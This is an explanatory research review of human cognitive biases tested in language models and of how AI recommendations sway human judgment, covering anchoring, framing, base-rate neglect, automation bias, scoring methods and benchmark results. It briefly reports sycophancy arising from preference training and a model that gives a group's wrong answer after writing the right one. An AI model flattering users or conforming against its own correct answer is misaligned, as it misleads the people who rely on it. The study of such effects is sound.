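# Human reasoning biases in AI systems, and the effect of AI recommendations on human judgment

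## Reasoning biases, language models and the ways each is measured

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard, such as logic, probability theory or consistency. Inaccurate judgments are not necessarily biased, because their errors may not be systematic. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the guesses are merely noisy if the errors scatter evenly around the true figure, but they are biased if nearly everyone guesses high after hearing a large, unrelated number. Psychologists have documented many such biases in people over the past half century.

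A language model is a program that writes text. Companies build it from text that people wrote and later adjust it using people's ratings, so it may pick up human errors along with human knowledge. Programs also influence people. Doctors see a program's reading of a scan before they write their own, and judges see a computed risk score before they set bail. This report covers whether language models make the errors that psychologists have found in people, and how AI advice changes a person's judgment. AI advice here means any recommendation, score, ranking or answer from an AI that a person sees before settling a decision.

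### Biases and the standards they break

Much of the research on bias goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people handle uncertain quantities with a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually serve them well but sometimes lead to severe and predictable errors. One such error is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number seen first pulls a person's estimate towards it. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. This is a bias whatever the true percentage is, because the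 wheel gave neither group any information about the United Nations.

Base-rate neglect breaks a more exact standard, Bayes' rule, which fixes how far evidence should move a belief. In its odds form the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Tversky and Kahneman gave people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely each sketch was to describe an engineer. They told some participants that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Because the sketches were the same in both conditions, the odds given in the first should have been about 5.4 times those in the second ((70/30) ÷ (30/70)). Participants in both conditions gave essentially the same answers. They said 50 percent even for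 a sketch of a well-liked and able man named Dick, which was written to give no clue to his profession. People who saw no sketch used the proportions correctly.

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate with a record of concern about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more likely. Yet 85 percent of respondents chose it when they saw only those two options, according to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), who cite the 1983 results. Some psychologists doubt that all of these people reasoned badly. Respondents may take "bank teller"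 to imply "and not a feminist", or understand "probable" in a looser everyday sense, and the error becomes much rarer when the question asks for counts of people instead of probabilities. The dispute also matters for language models, because a model trained on ordinary language may have learned to interpret the words in the same way.

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same facts are worded differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. When the choice was between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72 percent chose the certain option. A second group read that 400 people would die under the same certain option, and only 22 percent chose it. The usual standard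 for such choices is expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. Expected utility allows either choice here, because a cautious person may place extra value on certainty about lives, but it does not allow the choice to change with the wording.

That difference is easy to miss. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, illustrate another bias, the overweighting of losses, with a choice between 100 coins for sure and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. They count the sure option as biased because the gamble pays 150 on average. But someone who values each extra coin a little less than the last can prefer the sure 100 without violating any axiom of expected utility. The choice is an error only by the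 narrower standard of maximising average winnings. Anyone who claims that a model or a person is biased should therefore specify the standard they are using.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define confirmation bias as the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information that confirms existing beliefs. The classic demonstration is from 1960, when the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, which 8, 10, 12 also fits, so the answer doesn't show which rule is correct. Only a triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 3, could expose the mistake. Wason reported in *On the Failure to Eliminate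 Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* that six of 29 participants reached the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

Research on language models has paid more attention to social bias than to cognitive bias. Social bias is the different treatment of people by group, such as race or sex. Knipper and colleagues distinguish the two, and the distinction is usually clear. For example, a model shows social bias if it rates the same job application lower under a woman's name, while it shows cognitive bias if it sets a salary too close to an arbitrary figure in the prompt. Social bias is also relevant to how AI recommendations affect human judgment, because people who follow a biased recommendation can take on its bias.

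### How a language model is made

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. Because the text is mostly human writing, Knipper and colleagues expect the model to reflect human-like biases as well as human language. But the text also includes psychology textbooks that explain Linda and the bank tellers, so a model may answer a famous puzzle correctly because its training text included the solution.

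A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which continues the training on examples of requests paired with good answers until the model carries out requests.

Developers next train the language model on human preferences. Raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its predictions as scores, adjusting the language model towards answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It rewards answers that raters like, which are not always true. If raters favour answers that agree with them, the model can become sycophantic, or inclined to agree with or flatter its user.

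Many current models are further trained to reason. Developers give the model problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, let it write out its intermediate steps, and reward the attempts that end correctly. The resulting reasoning model writes out long working before its answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) explains why this might affect bias. A common theory in psychology attributes anchoring and framing to fast, associative thinking, which slower deliberation can override. If the written working serves as deliberation, more of it should mean less bias. But the estimates and trade-offs in bias tests seldom have a checkable answer, so the training may not directly reward anything relevant to them.

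The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Researchers therefore ask a model each question several times and average the results.

### Scoring a model's answers

The cleanest test uses two versions of one question that differ only in the feature expected to cause the bias: a control prompt without it and a treatment prompt with it. Kraishan used managerial decisions with numbered answer options, put each version to the model ten times, and computed a signed bias score:

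s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and k is +1 if the added feature raises people's answers and −1 if it lowers them. For example, on an 11-point scale with an anchor that raises people's answers, k is +1. If the model's answers average 4.0 without the anchor and 6.5 with it, the score is 2.5/10, or 0.25. A fall from 4.0 to 1.5 would give −0.25. Dividing by n − 1 keeps scores between −1 and +1, so results from scales of different lengths can be compared.

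A positive score means that the answers moved in the human direction, and a negative score means that they moved the opposite way. A negative score still counts as bias in Kraishan's sense, because an irrelevant feature should not have changed the answer, so he also reports the size of the score without its sign. Two questions with scores of 0.25 and −0.25 average to zero, which would suggest no bias, but their average size is 0.25. A score near zero can also mislead when the control answers are already close to the top of the scale. If they average 10 on a scale from 1 to 11, they can rise by only one point, and the score cannot exceed 0.1.

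Knipper and colleagues use a simpler measure, the share of answers that match the biased option. It needs no control prompt and is easy to understand, but it does not separate bias from guessing. A model that chose at random between two options would give the "biased" answer half the time, while its signed score would average about zero. Percentages of biased answers and signed scores are therefore not interchangeable, even when both describe anchoring.

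Anchoring has a measure of its own, which psychologists built for people. In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first asked a calibration group to estimate a set of quantities without any anchor. They then took a low anchor and a high anchor from those estimates, at the 15th and 85th percentiles, and asked new participants to judge whether the true value lay above or below the anchor before making their own estimate. The anchoring index is:

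(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An anchoring index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchors did. The wheel-of-fortune medians give (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. The index is sensitive to the choice of anchors. *What have I just done?*, a later paper on anchoring, cites a question about the length of the Mississippi River with anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles. Had the high anchor been 200,000 miles, the denominator would have grown about a hundredfold, but people's estimates surely would not have. The index would then have dropped close to zero even though the anchors still swayed people. Taking anchors from percentiles of real estimates avoids this problem.

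### Measuring the pull of advice

For people who receive advice, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person first estimates 40, sees advice of 60, and settles on 50, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The measure requires an estimate made before the advice appears, and it is undefined when the advice equals that estimate.

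Whether a high weight is good or bad depends on how accurate the adviser is relative to the person. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5, which puts the final estimate midway between theirs. If the adviser's typical error is half the person's, the best weight rises to 0.8. A person who moves from 40 to 50 gets closer to the truth if the true answer is 52, but further from it if the answer is 38. To judge the quality of a decision, researchers therefore need the true answer as well as the weight. They can then count cases of over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

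### Automation bias and its opposite

Concern about over-reliance on automation is older than language models. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago studied the effects of computers taking over more of the work in aircraft cockpits. They coined the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. In their account, this bias causes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid did not alert them to it, and errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary readings from their other instruments.

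In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight task. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and these students knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for students who worked without it. It gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. On average, they underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 percent of events when the true figure was 94. Overall, though, students did better with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 without it.

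Trained pilots, who might be more careful than students, also made these errors when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them in simulated flights with airline-type cockpits. The pilots sometimes "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared. Those who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but accountability that the experimenters imposed made no significant difference. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also found automation bias in both novices and experts.

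The opposite failure is to reject good advice. Romeo and Conti call it "disuse" when people don't use a sound system because they distrust it, and they also use the phrase "algorithmic aversion". A warning that makes people more suspicious of an AI may lead them to reject more of its correct answers as well as more of its mistakes, so a study that counts only one kind of error cannot show whether decisions improved.

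### Why the two questions need different studies

Language models are convenient subjects for bias tests. Each session can start without any memory of the last, so researchers can give the same model both the control and treatment prompts thousands of times. A person who sees both versions of the disease problem may notice that they are equivalent, so Tversky and Kahneman gave them to separate groups. Researchers can also retrain some models with one part of the training changed to see whether a bias appears, which they can't do with a person's upbringing.

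Testing a model for bias doesn't show what happens when a person reads its answer. A biased recommendation does little harm if the reader discounts it, and a model that passes every bias test can still make decisions worse if people follow it when it is wrong. Measuring how AI recommendations affect human judgment requires experiments in which some people decide with the AI and others without it, on problems with known answers. To find out whether the AI's errors still affect people after they stop using it, researchers must then remove the advice and test the same people again. Laboratory volunteers have less at stake than a doctor or a judge. Trials with professionals and records from systems in use come closer to real decisions, but the records seldom include the person's estimate before seeing the advice, which is needed to calculate the weight of advice.

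## Standard psychology questions put to language models

The simplest way to test a language model for a cognitive bias is to give it a question that psychologists once gave to people. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, did this with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Their tasks covered decision-making, information search, deliberation and causal reasoning. GPT-3 made the usual human error on the Linda problem, but small changes to a problem's wording could change its answers. Binz and Schulz warned that GPT-3's training text probably included the classic problems or close copies, so they also ran experiments in which a program generated the text of each trial.

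Some of these errors soon became less common. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested a series of OpenAI models on problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Among models released before ChatGPT, larger ones gave the tempting answer more often than smaller ones. The ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly.

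### Batteries of thousands of questions

A handful of famous problems can't show whether a bias is general, so later researchers wrote templates and filled them in many ways. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues chose 30 biases from a published list of 188, selecting ones that come up often in academic writing on management. They wrote a control and a treatment template for each bias. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, filled in the templates to suit 200 situations, such as a clinical operations manager deciding whether to start a Phase 3 drug trial. With five versions of each combination of bias and situation, there were 30,000 tests. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found possible flaws in three.

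In one anchoring test, a marketing manager has to choose a budget level for promoting a new service, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The treatment prompt adds a single question before the choice: does the manager intend to allocate more than 87 percent? The usual score is:

k × (control answer − treatment answer) / (the larger of the two answers)

Here k sets the sign, as in Kraishan's score. But this score divides by the larger answer instead of the length of the scale, so shifts of the same size can get different scores. On a scale from 1 to 7, a move from 1 to 3 scores 0.67, while a move from 5 to 7 scores 0.29.

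Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from eight developers, all released by October 2024. Most biases had positive average scores, meaning they went in the same direction as in humans, and only two went strongly in the opposite direction. Framing averaged 0.41 and anchoring 0.39, but models differed widely. On anchoring, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.67, GPT-4o 0.60 and WizardLM-2 7B −0.05. Neither a model's size nor its general capability clearly predicted how biased it was.

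The evidence comparing models is weaker than the evidence that biases exist. Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that picked options at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, as expected, but its average absolute score was 0.54, which makes it look more "biased" than any of the 20 real models, which scored between 0.32 and 0.41. Ranking models by absolute score therefore penalises erratic answers as well as biased ones.

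Knipper and colleagues worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates for eight biases, rather than having a model write them. A program filled in each template 25 times with random numbers and phrases from prepared lists, producing 5,500 scenarios. The researchers gave the models each scenario at five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with instructions, quality criteria and true background information. They tested 45 models, some at several randomness settings, and collected nearly 2.9 million answers. The models answered in their own words, and a program inferred each model's choice from the options it mentioned and the positive or negative words around them.

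Every model gave some biased answers. The average share ranged from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. The table gives the percentage of biased answers for five of the models. Representativeness bias means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype or expectation.

| Model and year of release | Anchoring | Confirmation | Framing | Representativeness | All eight biases |
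|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (2025) | 27.9 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 28.1 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 21.4 | 0.8 | 19.0 | 47.3 | 17.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 21.3 | 13.6 | 25.5 | 45.4 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 35.0 | 1.7 | 30.3 | 49.4 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (2024) | 43.7 | 59.7 | 70.4 | 57.2 | 57.3 |

A model can be almost free of one bias and still be prone to another. GPT-4.1 almost never gave the answer that counted as confirmation bias, but it gave the answer that counted as representativeness bias nearly half the time.

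Larger models generally did better, up to a point. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models from 2024 show this most clearly, because they form one family in seven sizes. The share of biased answers was 57.3 percent at 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), 38.9 percent at 7 billion, and 30.6 percent at both 32 billion and 72 billion. Malberg and colleagues found no trend with size, perhaps because their models came from many families and differed in many other ways.

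More detailed prompts modestly reduced the average share of biased answers, from 39.0 percent at the lowest level of detail to 34.5 percent at the highest. The reduction was largest for availability bias, which is judging an event likely because an example comes easily to mind. The share of answers showing this bias fell from 27.8 percent to 12.9 percent at the fourth level. But extra detail increased overattribution, the tendency to blame a person's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain, from 33.3 percent at the first level to 47.7 percent at the third. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the added detail drew attention to the misleading parts of the scenario.

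### Preferences and beliefs

The batteries mix questions about what is true or probable with questions about what to choose. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) separated the two, giving models six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, most of them classics. They classified an answer as rational if it followed expected utility and Bayes' rule, human-like if it matched the error that most people make, and neither otherwise.

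One of the preference questions is a pair of gambles that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In the first, you receive $1,000 and must then choose between:

- A: a 50 percent chance of winning another $1,000, and otherwise nothing
- B: $500 for sure

Most people choose B. In the second, you receive $2,000 and must then choose between:

- C: a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000, and otherwise no loss
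- D: a loss of $500 for sure

Here most people choose C. But the two problems offer the same final amounts. A and C both leave you with either $1,000 or $2,000, at even odds, and B and D both leave you with $1,500. Write u(x) for the value that a person places on ending up with x dollars on top of what they already own. Someone who prefers B to A must have

u(1,500) > ½u(1,000) + ½u(2,000)

and someone who prefers C to D must have

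u(1,500) < ½u(1,000) + ½u(2,000)

No values of u satisfy both, so anyone who makes the two usual choices violates expected utility. Kahneman and Tversky explained these choices by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point instead of as final wealth, and that they avoid risk over gains but seek it over losses. Unlike the 100-coin gamble described earlier, this pair shows an inconsistency without assuming anything about how much risk a person should accept.

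Bini and colleagues tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 in the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. In each family they compared an older model with a newer one, and a small version of the newer model with a large one. On questions about preferences, the newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 gave the human-like answer to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about beliefs, the newer and larger models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Three of the four large models answered most belief questions rationally, but Llama's did not.

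These are small numbers, and a single question can account for the gap between two models. Nor does a low count of human-like answers make the older models rational, since some of their answers fell into neither class. But two experiments closer to real financial decisions gave a similar pattern. In one, models saw 40 past values of a fluctuating quantity and forecast the next ones. The quantity followed

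xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where μ is a constant, ρ is the share of one period's value that carries over to the next, and ε is random noise. People tend to forecast as if ρ were larger than it is, so they expect a high value to be followed by more high values. The smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) made the same mistake, while the larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast with roughly the true ρ. In the other experiment, models saw charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. The larger models were the more human-like here. Their investments depended more on the visually striking parts of the chart, as people's do.

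Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases by telling each model, before the questions, to think of itself as a rational investor who makes decisions using expected utility. This made answers to both kinds of question modestly more rational. Adding useful information to the role instruction did not reduce the biases.

### Questions the model may already know

Bini and colleagues took their questions from published experiments, and textbooks report both what people chose and what the right answer was. A model that had learned this literature well might reproduce the majority's choice on questions about preferences and the correct answer on questions about beliefs, which is the pattern they found in the large models. They suggest different explanations, conjecturing that training on human preferences led to the human-like choices and that more data and computing power led to the correct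 answers. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using the questions alone.

Researchers call this problem contamination. It can hide a bias if the model has learned the solution, or make the model seem biased if it has learned what participants usually do. To detect contamination, Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic experiments in their textbook form and in a matching form with invented content. He also varied whether the prompt named the experiment or presented it as a routine task.

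Naming the experiment had the clearest effect on conformity, which is a response to social pressure more than a reasoning bias. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people had to say which of three lines matched a reference line after several others, secretly working with Asch, had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of answers followed the group. Bose showed models a transcript of such wrong answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (2025) never conformed in 120 trials when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but it conformed in 83.3 percent of trials when the prompt called the task a replication of Asch. In the invented version, which used strings of symbols instead of lines, naming the experiment raised conformity from zero to 39.2 percent. The model sometimes wrote down the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead.

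Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (2024) almost never conformed under the same conditions. But when the prompt named the experiment and also described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, it conformed in 46.2 percent of the textbook trials and only 3.8 percent of the invented ones. This gap suggests that the model recalled the specific experiment, because a general tendency to conform should have appeared in the invented trials too.

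Bose's result shows that one model's behaviour can depend almost entirely on being told which effect is under study. It doesn't show that ordinary bias tests are contaminated, because those tests rarely name the experiment, and he has not tested whether a model that recognises an unnamed experiment behaves the same way. He ran his other four experiments only on gpt-oss-120B. In those, naming the experiment made no difference to anchoring, and the sunk-cost effect (continuing with a failing project because of money already spent) did not appear at all.

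Researchers usually use new content, such as Malberg and colleagues' 200 management situations or Knipper and colleagues' random numbers, so that a model is unlikely to have seen the exact question before. This offers less protection against a model that has learned the underlying puzzle, because a base-rate problem about an invented disease is still recognisable as a base-rate problem. For many purposes that hardly matters, since a model that applies the right rule to any version of the puzzle has stopped making the error. But it might not apply the rule to a real decision that does not look like a puzzle.

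### Format and option order

Models sometimes favour an option because of its position in the list, so Malberg and colleagues reversed the options in a random half of their tests. Their comparison of control and treatment answers also helps keep this preference from being counted as a bias. If a model always picks the first option, both answers are the same and the score is zero, even if the model has the bias being tested. If researchers simply count biased answers instead, a preference for the first option raises or lowers the score depending on where the biased option stands, unless they vary its position.

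The order of information still influences recent models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models that could search for information, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave them pages of search results that differed only in which result came first. In one set of trials, putting a result first raised its influence in nine of the ten models, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. In a second, "passive" set, only one model showed a detectable effect. The paper calls this anchoring, but it is better understood as an order effect, because no estimate is being pulled toward a number. "Anchoring" scores from different papers may therefore measure different things.

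The scale on which a model answers can matter just as much. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave probability problems to Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6. Asking for answers on a scale of 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100 raised the average error by 6.8 percentage points, even though the problems contained the same facts. The extra error presumably came from converting to an unfamiliar scale, but someone who saw only the answers could easily have mistaken it for poor judgment.

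Failures to answer can make a model appear more resistant to bias. Knipper and colleagues sort answers into biased, unbiased and unrelated, then divide the number of biased answers by the total, so unrelated answers lower the bias score. The smallest model in Malberg and colleagues' study, Llama 3.2 1B (2024), had some of the lowest bias scores, but it also failed to choose an option in 33 percent of tests.

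### When a "biased" answer is reasonable

Testing a model for a human bias requires a real human effect for comparison, but some effects in the psychology literature have proved hard to reproduce. Knipper and colleagues left out biases that lacked robust replications. Malberg and colleagues chose biases by how often management papers mention them, which measures popularity more than reliability. If people do not reliably show an effect, a model's failure to show it is not evidence that the model reasons better than they do.

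Even where a bias is well established in humans, researchers may score a sensible answer from a model as an error. Knipper and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024, who was more likely to be a photographer, Benjamin, who had tattoos and a baggy designer shirt, or James, who was formally dressed. The model could also answer that they were equally likely. It chose Benjamin because his style was more common in creative fields, though its answer acknowledged that there was no definitive link between clothes and profession. The researchers scored this as representativeness bias. But the question was who was *more likely*, and if photographers dress casually more often than other people do, Benjamin is the better answer by Bayes' rule. It is reasonable to use such a description, and the error that Tversky and Kahneman found was neglecting the base rate because of it.

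Another of their examples has the opposite fault. It offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and one with an 83 percent success rate, and counts the second as the biased choice. If success means survival, the second surgeon is worse, since 17 percent of the patients die. But a framing effect requires the same facts in different words, and these surgeons have different death rates. A model that picks the second surgeon has made a mistake, but it may be a mistake in arithmetic.

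Anchoring raises the same difficulty. If someone asks a manager whether she intends to spend more than 87 percent of a budget, she may reasonably infer that figures near 87 are worth considering. Bose found that anchors had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of real quantities, but almost completely determined its estimates of quantities he had invented. The anchor was the only number the model had for the invented quantities, and Bose notes that using it may have been rational, even though the result looks like extreme bias.

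The contrast also suggests that anchoring tests partly measure knowledge. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that Llama and Qwen models resisted anchors better when they were more confident, whether or not they were right. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found less anchoring in the larger ones and in reasoning models. Those models may be better at ignoring irrelevant numbers, or they may have learned more of the answers.

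Researchers can remove much of the ambiguity by telling the model where the number came from, as Tversky and Kahneman did when they spun a wheel in front of their participants. AnchorBench, a set of anchoring tests that Yiderigun Borjigin and colleagues published in August 2026, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. Jhang applied the same idea to several biases in some of the newest models tested this way.

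### Models from late 2026

Jhang ran his main tests in October and November 2026 on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two settings for how much it reasons), together with the older gpt-oss-120B and the small Qwen3-8B, both from 2025. For anchoring, he set a high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and a low one at the true value divided by 1.5. He told the model that the number came either from an unrelated random-number generator or from a reliable source. His index follows Jacowitz and Kahneman's, but with logarithms, so that it measures proportional changes:

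[ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

If the true value is 400, the anchors are 600 and about 267. A model that answers 440 after the high anchor and 400 after the low one has an index of about 0.12.

With random anchors, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, and gpt-oss-120B's was 0.04. Qwen3-8B's was 0.95, meaning its estimates moved almost as far as the anchors did. Because the prompt said the numbers were random, that shift is much harder to justify as a sensible inference. The low scores are harder to interpret, because a model that can already give the right answer doesn't need an anchor. In a preliminary check, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already give so many of the true values that Jhang dropped their formal anchoring tests. These questions can't show how an anchor would affect such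 models when they are unsure of the answer.

Base-rate neglect had all but vanished. Jhang wrote new scenarios that stated a base rate and the accuracy of a test. For example, if 1 percent of people have a condition and the test detects 90 percent of cases but also flags 10 percent of healthy people, the chance that a person who tests positive has the condition is

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.083

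or 8.3 percent. Asked directly, the models gave answers close to the exact ones, and their answers changed with the base rate almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. But these questions supply every number, so they mainly test whether a model knows the formula and can calculate. In the engineer and lawyer problem, people had to weigh a stated proportion against a vague description.

Some models did much worse when Jhang put the numbers into a prose story. Averaged over four ways of asking, gpt-oss-120B was off by only 0.3 percentage points. Gemma 4 26B was off by 6.4 points, Nemotron 3.5 Super by 23.8 and Qwen3-8B by 32.9, all three with reasoning turned off. Jhang did not test GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 on this version.

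For the conjunction fallacy, Jhang wrote new characters in the style of Linda. Tomasz, for instance, spends his weekends hiking with a camera and keeps a notebook of the birds he sees. In separate sessions, models judged how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver and how likely he was to be a truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting gave the conjunction a lower average probability than the single statement, as logic requires. These averages could hide violations in individual judgments, and Jhang did not test how often such violations occurred. A 2026 study he cites, by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, found violations in 18.8 percent of judgments by the older GPT-5 and 58.5 percent of judgments by people.

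In all four late-2026 configurations, answers moved a further 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points in the logical direction when the model rated all the statements about a character together rather than in separate questions. Seeing the statements side by side may make the rule easier to notice. But real decisions seldom come with the relevant comparison laid out, so the separate questions are probably a better guide to how a model will behave in use.

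Jhang's last test was of status quo bias, the tendency to favour an option because it is the current one or the default. In 32 everyday decisions, Jhang labelled one option as the current state or filled it in as the default, and said that the assignment was random and that switching cost nothing. He confirmed no effect of either label in any of the models he formally tested. The models were still open to influence from a recommendation with a good reason behind it. When he said instead that an independent adviser had looked into the person's circumstances and recommended an option, every model's estimate shifted towards it by more than five percentage points.

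## Experiments that change how a model reasons or is asked

Comparing two models can show that their biases differ but not why, because they differ in many ways at once. Researchers can get closer to a cause by asking a model the same questions while changing how much it reasons or what form of answer they request.

The main prediction, borrowed from psychology, is that writing out more reasoning should reduce a model's bias, as slower deliberation supposedly does for people. That premise is doubtful even for people. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi on four biases, including anchoring and base-rate neglect. The highest payments, worth more than a month's income and 100 times the usual stakes, made students take 40 percent longer but improved their performance only slightly or not at all.

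### Varying the amount of reasoning

Kraishan gave seven models from four families 30 management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' test set, five for each of six biases. He chose the models, which he dates to 2025 or later, to compare each family with and without reasoning. For Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, he used a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one from the same family, and he ran GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off. Where the model allowed it, he limited reasoning to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. He repeated everything ten times, for a total of 12,350 calls.

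The limits didn't work as intended. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within them, averaging 437, 575 and 620 tokens under the three limits above zero. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens under all three. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model could not switch reasoning off and often exceeded the limits, and 79 percent of R1's answers went over the 1,024-token limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used.

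Reasoning models were not less biased. In all four families, the average size of the bias, ignoring its sign, was slightly higher with reasoning. For GPT-5.1 it was 0.299 with reasoning on and 0.243 with it off. The average difference across families was 0.031, which could easily be due to chance. Bias also didn't reliably fall as a model reasoned more. The clearest evidence is from Claude Haiku 4.5, because the same model went from no reasoning to several hundred tokens of it and the size of its bias stayed about the same. The experiment didn't test much longer reasoning, since no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any question.

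The signed scores were more surprising. In the table, a p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, corrected for the six tests Kraishan ran. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Bias | Average signed score | Models with that sign | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 7 of 7 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | 7 of 7 | .010 |
| Escalation of commitment (sunk cost) | −0.070 | 7 of 7 | .197 |
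| Confirmation | −0.139 | 7 of 7 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | 7 of 7 | .256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | 6 of 7 | .256 |

Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. Framing reliably went in the opposite direction. Three other biases also leaned in the opposite direction in every model, but they did not pass the test.

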